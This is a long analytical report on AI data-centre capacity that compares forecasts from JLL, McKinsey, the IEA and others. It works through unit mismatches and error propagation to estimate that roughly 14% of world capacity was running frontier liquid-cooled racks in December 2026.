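Equipment makers want to show investors strong demand, and of the three figures they can usually choose from, orders are the largest and least reliable. A builder who fears a long wait may order the same coolant distribution units (CDUs) from two manufacturers and later cancel one order, but both manufacturers count the sale as an order until then. Other builders order a year early to hold a place in the queue. Orders can therefore double because builders are planning more halls, or only because they are more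 worried about delivery times.

Shipments exclude cancelled orders but still include equipment in warehouses and on unfinished sites. Revenue is the most carefully audited of the three measures, but it rises with prices as well as volumes and includes replacement parts. The useful number for ready capacity would be the count of coolant distribution units (CDUs) commissioned in halls with live power. Manufacturers are not well placed to know this number, but operators know it, and CoreWeave's active power figure is the closest any of these companies comes to publishing it.

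## Forecasts of future hosting capacity

Forecasters estimate future data-centre capacity by extending a past trend, by adding up announced projects and subtracting those likely to fail, or by estimating how much computing customers will want and calculating the capacity needed to supply it. The last method gives a target for hosting capacity rather than a prediction, because demand can exceed what builders manage to finish.

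### Extending a trend

If capacity is C today and doubles every d months, it will be C × 2^(t/d) after t months. The result is very sensitive to d. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 21 GW of IT power, which would grow to 672 GW by the end of 2030 if it doubled every 12 months, or 336 GW if it doubled every 15 months. Both figures are several times the capacity of all the world's data centres in 2025, so growth must slow at some point, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

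In a joint report, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the American power industry, forecast that AI capacity in the United States would grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. The 5 GW figure soon went out of date. By November 2026, the sites Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, had 15.7 GW of IT power.

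Epoch AI also finds that the IT power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued from Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, the largest site would have about 35 GW by late 2030. Current construction is already behind this pace. The trend implies a site of about 4 GW by mid-2028, but the largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW.

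The record for computing capacity at a single site is a poor guide to total capacity because a company can raise the record by putting more of its chips in one place. Epoch AI lists only five sites that held the record between August 2024 and May 2026. During 2025, the record rose almost fivefold, from 100,000 to 470,000 H100-equivalents, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled.

A single site can also raise the capacity record substantially. In early November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site held the record at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 had 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 had risen by 300 MW, which raised the record by 20% but added less than 1% to the world's AI capacity.

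### Adding up announced projects

A pipeline forecast multiplies the capacity of announced projects by the share likely to open. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026), for example, estimates that a little over 100 GW of the more than 200 GW announced will open in five years.

The lists differ greatly. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, tracks 190 GW worldwide in 777 projects announced since 2024. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts 241 GW in the United States alone, a third of it under active development, according to the American Public Power Association. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 proposals above 100 MW since 2021, totalling 306 GW. Developers proposed 181 GW of that in 2025, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) lists another 84 proposals from the first half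 of 2026.

Uptime also checked how the 250 proposals from 2021 to 2024 were progressing in January 2026:

| Status | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| First phases running | 12% |
| In planning or development, nothing running yet | 37% |
| Uncertain, delayed or stalled | 48% |
| Cancelled | 3% |

If the 49% in the first two rows go ahead, and the same rate applies to the whole pipeline, the completed sites will have 150 GW of the 306 GW of planned power. Uptime expects only half of the completed sites to reach their planned power, so its final estimate is about 25% of the pipeline, or 75 GW. This estimate leaves out any power from the sites that fall short. If those sites reach half of their planned power on average, the total is 112 GW. If the proposals state facility power, dividing 75 GW and 112 GW by a PUE of 1.3 gives a range of 58 to 87 GW of IT power.

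The 49% is a share of projects, so applying it to gigawatts assumes that large projects succeed as often as small ones. Seven campuses account for 45 GW of the pipeline. One of them is Data City, a 5 GW project in Laredo, Texas, whose developer planned to open the first 300 MW in 2026. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) found no news of the project since its announcement and no sign of construction in satellite images. The 2025 proposals may also fail more often than the older ones, and some that succeed will open after 2030.

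### How many projects open on time

Sightline Climate predicted that 8 to 11 GW of data-centre capacity would open worldwide in 2026. At least 16 GW was scheduled, but only about 5 GW was under construction early in the year. Since building usually takes 12 to 18 months, Sightline expected 30 to 50% of the 16 GW to be late. It found that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 was late, and the same rate in 2026 would leave almost 12 GW. Either result would beat the record set in 2025, when nearly 6 GW opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

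Some news outlets turned this into a claim that half of American data centres planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, object that Sightline's list leans towards speculative projects that no careful forecaster would have expected in 2026. They say two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, their own forecast of North American capacity for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own buildings and less than 5% for colocation.

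SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. But one of its predictions can be checked. It expected CoreWeave to have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, and CoreWeave reached that level in September.

Sites that are well into construction seem to open roughly as planned. For the five sites that were largest in November 2026, Epoch AI's June projections for that month totalled 4.7 million H100-equivalents, and its November estimates totalled 4.85 million. Meta's Prometheus had 770,000 instead of the projected 1 million, while Colossus 2 exceeded its projection of 1.1 million by a third. This comparison makes the projections look more accurate than they were, because a site with a serious delay would not have been among the five largest.

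A completion rate therefore applies only to the kind of list it came from. Using Uptime's 49% for sites whose steel frames are already standing would make the forecast much too low.

### Grid queues, equipment and opposition

The average wait for a grid connection exceeds four years in the main markets, according to JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*. Qu and colleagues cite waits of five to seven years in Northern Virginia. They project that 10 to 15% of data centres worldwide will still be waiting for a connection in 2030 if the industry relies on expanding local energy systems.

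However, connection queues greatly overstate how much will be built. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests, mostly from data centres, in a state whose record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of data-centre demand there as phantom. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* explains that developers often announce several projects at once to see which gets permits and power fastest.

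Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own power, but new gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). A turbine ordered now would probably come too late for 2030. For electrical equipment, Pilz and Heim cited waits of 40 to 50 weeks in 2022, and the IEA reports that supplies of transformers and turbines tightened further in the year before its 2026 report.

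Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly in the United States. The publication Heatmap counted two projects cancelled because of it in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (cited in Smolaks, 2026, *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*). Broader counts, which include delays, put the number of projects blocked or delayed at 75, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*) and 45, worth $68 billion, in the second (TechSpot, 2026, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion.

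Dollar values are hard to convert into capacity. JLL expects a new building to cost $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, and AI equipment can add as much as $25 million per megawatt. The $68 billion could therefore represent 6 GW if it covers only buildings, or as little as 1.9 GW if it includes the equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most of the losses are projects that existed only on paper, and that opposition usually slows a well-funded project rather than stopping it.

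Knuhtsen and colleagues' main example is a campus in New Mexico that Oracle plans to use for OpenAI. The project depended on two gas-fired power systems, each designed to stay just under a pollution limit that triggers stricter review. The state received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, but these need a gas pipeline that regulators have not approved. Oracle has told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, Epoch AI projects completion in 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029. The site's planned IT power is 1,750 MW, so the choice of date noticeably changes any forecast for 2028.

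### Working back from demand

A demand forecast starts with the amount of work people will want computers to do, multiplies it by the energy each task needs, and converts the result into data-centre power. Errors in either number compound over time. If the number of AI tasks triples every year and the energy per task halves, power demand grows 1.5-fold a year, or 7.6-fold in five years. If the energy per task instead falls by 60% a year, demand grows only 2.5-fold in five years.

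McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* forecasts that data-centre demand will rise from 82 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030. Training would grow from 23 to 62 GW, inference from 21 to 93 GW, and everything else from 38 to 64 GW. McKinsey says more efficient chips and software, and limits on construction, could cut growth to 4–7% a year. If that rate applies to inference, inference would need 25 to 29 GW in 2030, and the total would be about 150 to 155 GW.

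McKinsey's estimate of AI demand in 2025 also looks high. It is 44 GW, but Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of that year would need about 30 GW, including cooling. McKinsey may be counting ordinary servers that support AI work. If it isn't, and demand grows from 30 GW at the rate McKinsey forecasts, AI would need about 106 GW in 2030 instead of 155 GW.

### Comparing forecasts for 2030

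| Source | Total | AI part | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | 103 GW in 2025, 200 GW in 2030 | about 26 GW to 100 GW | probably IT capacity | supply, probably from projects and trends |
| McKinsey | 82 GW in 2025, 219 GW in 2030 | 44 GW to 155 GW | GW of demand, type unspecified | demand from workloads |
| Gergs and Saadi (ABI Research) | 24.4 GW in 2025, about 60 GW in 2030 | about 30 GW in 2030 | IT capacity in active use, without colocation | use, by workload and operator |
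| IEA | 485 TWh in 2025, about 970 TWh in 2030 | AI-focused sites triple | electricity consumed | demand, from server shipments |
| TechInsights | over 100 GW added in five years | – | GW, type unspecified | projects with a discount |

The AI figures for JLL are its total capacity multiplied by its estimates of AI's share of workloads, a quarter in 2025 and half in 2030. Gergs and Saadi give no total for 2030, so the 60 GW figure is based on a constant annual growth rate up to their forecast of 147 GW in 2035. They state growth of 27% a year, but a sixfold rise over ten years is about 20% a year.

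The IEA's 970 TWh would mean an average power draw of 111 GW over the year. Qu and colleagues describe the agency's four scenarios (Headwinds, High Efficiency, Base Case and Lift-Off) as combining different assumptions about AI adoption, efficiency and limits on construction. The scenarios therefore allow for some unmet demand.

McKinsey expects demand to grow by 137 GW, while JLL expects builders to add 97 GW. If both are right about the increase, some demand will go unmet, but the firms start from such different totals that the 40 GW difference is at best a rough estimate of the shortfall. JLL's forecast is more relevant to hosting capacity because it covers supply.

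All three forecasts imply that AI growth will slow sharply, to about 31% a year in JLL's figures, 29% in McKinsey's and 25% in the IEA's. The power needed by all AI chips sold roughly doubled in 2025, and the earlier extrapolation puts it at 48 GW by the end of 2026. JLL's forecast of 100 GW for 2030 would then be only about one doubling away. A slowdown is plausible given the queues for power, but if it comes a year or two later than forecast, all three AI forecasts will be far too low.

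### Testing the 40% ceiling

Pilz and Heim wrote in 2023 that world data-centre capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year, even if demand for AI exploded. Capacity was then normally growing by about 10% a year. They thought that spare grid power would run short and that builders would struggle to get the many specialised parts a data centre needs, as had happened during the pandemic. They called this part of their work speculative.

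| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| **All data centres** | | |
| Live capacity (Knight Frank) | 2020–2025 | 18% |
| Electricity consumption (IEA) | 2025 | 17% |
| Supply in major North American markets (CBRE) | 2025 | 36% |
| **AI only** | | |
| Electricity consumption of AI-focused sites (IEA) | 2025 | 50% |
| IT power needed by all AI chips sold | 2025 | about 110% |
| AI computing capacity | 2025 | about 200% |

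The forecast of total capacity has held. Even the highest regional growth rate, from Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown* (2026), is below 40%. The same article reports that capacity under construction in North America fell by nearly 6%, so growth there may slow.

AI capacity has grown much faster than 40% a year, partly because it started small and partly because AI hardware can move into existing buildings. Total growth equals AI's share of capacity times AI's growth rate, plus the same product for everything else. If nothing else grows, doubling AI capacity adds 25% to the total when AI is a quarter of capacity, as JLL estimates for 2025, and 50% when it is half. Rapid AI growth will therefore test the 40% ceiling on total growth more severely later in the decade. Once AI is half of capacity, it could not grow by more than 80% a year without breaking the ceiling,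 unless other uses shrink.

The ceiling is also too high to help choose between forecasts. At 40% growth a year, JLL's 103 GW would reach 554 GW by 2030, more than twice McKinsey's figure.

### Buildings designed before their chips

A Sightline analyst told Latitude Media that data centres due in 2025 were probably planned two to three years earlier. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the process can take more than four years from buying the land. A new building can therefore open with a layout that suits chips from one or two generations earlier.

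A hall that opens in December 2026 may have been designed in late 2023 for air-cooled H100 servers. A hall designed in 2024 for GB200 racks could likewise be outdated in 2027, when its tenant wants Vera Rubin racks. With 20 MW of IT power, it would have positions for about 133 GB200 racks but enough power for only 77 Vera Rubin racks, even after an upgrade at each rack.

Changing the design during construction causes delays. Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that builds data centres for CoreWeave, cited a redesign for the GB200 as one reason its campus in Denton, Texas, was late. Permits, bad weather and other construction problems also delayed it.

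Builders can reduce the risk by putting up the shell first and choosing the power and cooling equipment as late as possible. McKinsey reports that factory-made modules can cut delivery times by up to half and now come ready for liquid cooling. If an owner guesses wrong, McKinsey estimates that a retrofit costs $4–7 million per megawatt for colocation firms and $20–30 million for hyperscalers. The hyperscaler figure is about twice JLL's figure for a new building, so it probably includes more than power and cooling.

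Some new AI halls won't be designed to host frontier racks. McKinsey expects training racks to draw 100 to 200 kW or more, but inference racks 30 to 150 kW. Part of the 93 GW it forecasts for inference could therefore be in new buildings that can't power a GB300 rack.

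## Calculating the share, and how far the errors carry

Suppose an estimator wants to know what share of the world's data-centre capacity was running frontier chips in December 2026. This sets the date and the meaning of "can host" (capacity in use). IT power is the best unit, because most inventories use it. The calculation is then:

share in use = IT power of running frontier racks ÷ IT power of all data centres

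The numerator comes from chip sales, after subtracting older chips and those not yet installed. The denominator comes from an inventory that covers every kind of building the chips could be in. The estimator adds suitable empty halls to calculate ready capacity. All of these inputs are uncertain, so the answer has to be a range.

### What mismatched inputs do

Dividing one published figure for 2025 by another can give almost any answer:

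| AI power at the end of 2025 | World capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 GW (chips alone) | 103 GW (JLL) | about 10% |
| 21 GW (IT power) | 103 GW (JLL) | 20% |
| 30 GW (facility power) | 103 GW (JLL) | 29% |
| 21 GW (IT power) | 60 GW (Knight Frank) | 35% |
| 21 GW (IT power) | 24.4 GW (ABI) | 86% |
| 30 GW (facility power) | 24.4 GW (ABI) | 123% |

The 10% is too low because it leaves out the rest of each server and the network.

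The 29% comes from dividing Epoch AI's facility power by JLL's total of 103 GW, which is probably IT power. Using IT power for both gives 20%. If JLL's total is facility power, 29% is a like-for-like ratio, but a peak PUE of 1.2 for the AI sites would lower it to 24%. JLL announced its figures on 6 January 2026, so its 2025 total probably relies on data from before the end of the year.

The two figures behind the 35% use the same units but cover different data centres. Knight Frank's figure leaves out companies' own data centres and some or all of mainland China, while the 21 GW includes chips in both. The 35% is therefore too high for the world as a whole.

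The 123% is impossible, because AI chips can't occupy more than 100% of capacity. Gergs and Saadi of ABI exclude colocation and count only capacity in active use. The 30 GW includes chips in rented halls, chips still in boxes, and power for cooling. Counting only IT power lowers the result to 86%, which is still wrong and more likely to mislead because it looks plausible. Gergs and Saadi expect AI to account for only 38% of demand in 2026.

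Even the 20% includes chips that weren't running. If installation takes one quarter, about 17 GW of AI equipment was in operation at the end of 2025, or roughly 16% of JLL's total.

### The same calculation for December 2026

Extrapolating from chip sales gives 48 GW of IT power for all AI chips sold by the end of 2026. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 39 GW of that would be running by then.

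| AI equipment at the end of 2026 | Share of JLL's 115 GW | Share of Knight Frank's 74 GW |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold, 48 GW | 42% | 65% |
| AI chips running, 39 GW | 34% | 53% |
| Sites that Epoch AI tracks, 15.7 GW | 14% | 21% |

The last row is a minimum, because Epoch AI has identified only some of the world's AI sites.

The other rows may be too high. In them, running AI equipment grows by 22 GW in 2026, from 17 to 39 GW, but JLL and Knight Frank expected total capacity to grow by 12 to 14 GW. At least 8 to 10 GW would have had to go into existing space, such as converted halls or capacity that tenants were leasing but not using. That is possible, since Gergs and Saadi report that the largest hyperscalers have much more capacity available than they use. If there was less suitable space than that, either more chips are waiting or the sales extrapolation is too high.

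Memory supply is another reason for caution. The IEA (2026) cites analysts who estimate that production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The extrapolation puts 2026 sales at 27 GW of IT power, or about 24 GW of servers without the 14% for other IT equipment, which is close to that maximum. If sales only doubled in 2026, they would come to about 19 GW of servers.

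### Checking the totals against electricity use

Electricity use is a partial check on the world capacity totals. The IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 equals an average draw of about 55 GW. Dividing that draw by IT capacity × PUE gives the utilisation implied by a capacity total.

Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares the IEA's figure with a much higher one from S&P Global, 788 TWh. It attributes 150 to 200 TWh of that to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. Without mining, S&P's total is about 590 to 640 TWh, or an average of 67 to 73 GW. With a PUE of 1.3, the two sources imply:

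| World IT capacity in 2025 | Utilisation from the IEA's total | Utilisation from S&P's total, without mining |
|---|---|---|
| JLL, 103 GW | 41% | 50–54% |
| Knight Frank, 60 GW | 71% | 86–93% |
| ABI, 24.4 GW | 175% | 212–230% |

ABI's figure can't be a world total, but it is plausible for the buildings it covers. Hyperscalers own about 28% of world capacity. If they also accounted for 28% of the IEA's estimate of data-centre electricity use, the utilisation of ABI's 24.4 GW would be about 49%.

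Knight Frank's 71% is within the 60–80% that Epoch AI gives as typical for AI data centres, but high for a world average that includes many lightly used ordinary servers. The electricity total also covers companies' own data centres, which Knight Frank doesn't count. If these use 30% of the electricity, in line with their share of capacity, the figure drops to about 50%.

JLL's 41% seems low but is believable. The AI equipment running in 2025 had an average IT capacity of about 12 GW. At 70% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, it drew about 10 GW. The remaining 45 GW of demand would then come from about 86 GW of other IT capacity, which implies 40% utilisation at a PUE of 1.3.

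The result also depends on the PUE, which the IEA puts at 1.1 to 1.2 for the best hyperscale sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run ones. A world average of 1.2 would raise the utilisation implied by JLL's total to 45%, and 1.5 would lower it to 36%. A total of 80 GW would imply 53% utilisation and 130 GW would imply 33%, so the check can't show which of these totals is closer to the true figure.

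Both electricity totals are modelled estimates, not meter readings. The IEA (2025) explains in a presentation that its model uses data from the research firm IDC for both the stock of IT equipment and how it operates. S&P starts with installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it. Dividing S&P's electricity total by a capacity total therefore partly recovers S&P's assumption about usage.

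### From all AI chips to liquid-cooled racks

Racks like the GB200 NVL72 held a minority of the AI equipment running at the end of 2025. They accounted for 5 to 7 GW of the IT power sold, of which 2 to 5 GW was running. The running racks made up 2–5% of JLL's total, compared with 16% for all running AI equipment.

Percentages based on recent sales or computing power can overstate the frontier share. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the B300, the newest Blackwell GPU, accounted for most of the computing power that Nvidia was selling, but this describes recent sales rather than the stock of chips in data centres. NVL72 racks made up about 30–40% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, but only a quarter to a third of the electrical power.

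The sales extrapolation gives 10 to 18 GW for NVL72 racks running in December 2026, with a midpoint of 14 GW. There is no good count of Google's Ironwood chips for late 2026, but 1 to 3 million in service would add about 1 to 3 GW. Amazon's newest chips would also add to the total, but they are left out because there is no count of them.

The middle estimate is therefore 16 GW, or 14% of JLL's 115 GW. Measured by facility power, with a PUE of 1.2 for the frontier sites and 1.3 for the world, the share is 13%. Satellite evidence supports a minimum of about 3%, based on the 3.75 GW at the five large sites where the chips appear to be mostly Blackwell.

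The middle estimate for the end of 2025 is about 3%, so the share more than quadrupled in a year. An estimate even six months old would be badly out of date.

### Ready capacity

No organisation seems to have published a world figure for ready or convertible capacity. The estimates below are original calculations for December 2026, based on whether a hall can host a GB300 rack. The low and high columns combine the assumptions that give the lowest and highest shares.

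| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 racks running | 10 GW | 14 GW | 18 GW |
| Ironwood chips running | 1 GW | 2 GW | 3 GW |
| **Capacity in use** | 11 GW | 16 GW | 21 GW |
| Empty ready space, relative to capacity in use | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| **Ready capacity** | 12 GW | 20 GW | 29 GW |
| World IT capacity | 125 GW | 115 GW | 88 GW |
| **Share in use** | 9% | 14% | 24% |
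| **Share ready** | 10% | 17% | 33% |

The estimate of empty ready space is a judgement. CoreWeave appears to have almost none, and Knight Frank describes vacancy in Northern Virginia, Phoenix, Dallas and Atlanta as historically low, which supports a figure near 10%.

On the other hand, the IEA notes that operators fill data centres gradually. At Huawei's Horinger campus, the empty space equalled about a third of the capacity in use. The installation delay also meant that 4 to 5 GW of NVL72 racks had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2026. Technicians were probably testing some of them in finished halls. These points support a figure of 25% or more.

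World capacity would be 88 GW if JLL's forecast refers to facility power and the average PUE is 1.3. It would be 125 GW if all 22 GW of growth in running AI equipment had gone into new buildings and nothing else had opened or closed.

With a Vera Rubin rack as the test, the ready share would be lower, but there isn't enough evidence to say by how much.

### Convertible capacity

The middle estimate leaves 95 GW that is not ready. A hall can reasonably count as convertible if its owner could refit it within two years, for less than the cost of a new building and without a larger grid connection.

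JLL's figures for 2025 include 31 GW in companies' own data centres. If that hasn't changed and little of it is ready, the other 64 GW belongs to hyperscalers and landlords. The table splits the 64 GW between them in proportion to their 2025 capacity in JLL's figures.

| Owner | Not ready | Assumed convertible | Convertible capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 26 GW | 40–70% | 10–18 GW |
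| Landlords (leased space) | 38 GW | 20–50% | 8–19 GW |
| Companies running their own sites | 31 GW | 5–20% | 2–6 GW |
| **Total** | 95 GW | | 20–43 GW |

Convertible capacity is therefore 17–38% of the world total. Adding the middle estimate for ready capacity gives 35–55% that could host GB300 racks now or after a retrofit.

The percentages in the third column are informed guesses, since no survey has measured them. Hyperscalers get the highest range because, unlike landlords, they don't have to work around tenants. Many company sites are too small to be worth converting.

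The evidence on cost is mixed. The IEA lists liquid-cooling support among the features that are "difficult or costly to retrofit", which favours the low end. McKinsey's cost estimate for converting colocation space favours the high end, because it is only about 35–60% of what JLL expects a new building to cost.

Most of these 20 to 43 GW are already in use. An owner who converts a hall has to move its working servers, scrap them or fit them into less space.

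### How errors combine

When an estimator divides one uncertain number by another, independent error factors a and b combine as follows:

combined factor = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

Suppose the numerator has an error factor of 1.4, which Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates for individual sites to stay within. Suppose the denominator has an error factor of 1.7, the ratio of JLL's world total to Knight Frank's. The combined factor is about 1.9, so if the estimated share is 20%, the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 37%.

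The formula assumes that both factors represent the same level of confidence. It also treats the gap between JLL and Knight Frank as random error, although much of it arises because the two firms count different buildings. An estimator can remove that part of the error by choosing the total that fits the question.

Shared inputs can make the combined error larger or smaller. If the two errors always push the share in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 1.4 × 1.7, or about 2.4. If the AI power and the world total are both too high for the same reason, the errors partly cancel. For example, Synergy infers the capacity of companies' own data centres from hardware sales, so overstated server sales could inflate both numbers.

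Sources that share an input can also agree without confirming each other. The IEA's 2026 model uses shipment data from the research firm Omdia, and Smith and colleagues' estimate of how many Blackwell GPUs are in NVL72 racks also relies on Omdia. An error in Omdia's data could affect both the IEA's figure for AI electricity and the estimate of frontier capacity in use.

The estimate that 14% is in use has four main sources of error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales typically allow for a factor of 1.5 either way. Reasonable factors for the others are 1.2 for the installation delay, 1.1 for the proportion of GPUs in NVL72 racks, and 1.2 for world capacity. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is 1.6 and the range is 9–23%. The table's range for ready capacity is almost the same, at 9–24%, but it excludes errors in chip sales and is calculated as if the other errors all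 go the same way. If all four errors go the same way, the range for capacity in use widens to 6–33%.

### What moves the answer most

Changing one choice at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the 14% estimate for December 2026 | New share |
|---|---|
| **Definition** | |
| Count ready and convertible capacity | 35–55% |
| Count all running AI chips | 34% |
| Count ready capacity | 17% |
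| **Denominator** | |
| Use Knight Frank's 74 GW | 22% |
| Treat JLL's 115 GW as facility power | 18% |
| **Installation delay** | |
| One quarter | 16% |
| Two quarters | 12% |
| **Chip split** | |
| 75% to 90% of Blackwell GPUs sold in 2026 are in NVL72 racks | 12–15% |

The share depends most on the definition used, because including convertible capacity raises it by a factor of 2.5 to 4. Changing the denominator raises it by a factor of at most 1.6. The chip split now matters least, because Nvidia sells most of its GPUs in NVL72 racks. It mattered more at the end of 2025, when the plausible range for the split was 65–90%.

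Someone who says 15% and someone who says 50% are probably using different meanings of "can host", so more precise chip counts would do little to settle their disagreement.

### Why published shares are higher

Published percentages usually describe AI as a whole. JLL's estimate that AI accounted for a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025 includes work on H100s and other older chips. A share of workloads also need not equal a share of power. Peck's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn* reports JLL's forecast for 2030 as half of all data-centre capacity, but JLL's own outlook gives it as half of workloads.

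Our World in Data estimates from IEA figures that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 32% of the total for all data centres. That is an average of nearly 18 GW, but the AI equipment running that year could have drawn only about 14 GW on average, even at full power with a PUE of 1.2. The IEA figure is probably higher because it covers whole data centres with large numbers of AI servers, and so can include ordinary servers and storage. The IEA may also count AI chips that Epoch AI doesn't track.

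Kauf's presentation for the IEA has the closest thing to a published figure for the narrower share. It plots the installed capacity of large AI data centres up to January 2026 on a scale that ends at 8 GW, which would be just under 8% of JLL's total for 2025. But that capacity may include large data centres full of air-cooled H100s and leave out smaller ones with GB300 racks.

Another rough comparison is to multiply AI's share of data centres by TrendForce's estimate of liquid cooling's share within AI data centres. For 2025, JLL's figure of a quarter times 33% gives about 8%, and for 2026, ABI's figure of 38% times 47% gives about 18%. Both results are higher than the middle estimates for frontier chips in use (3% and 14%), as expected, because operators also use liquid cooling for older chips.
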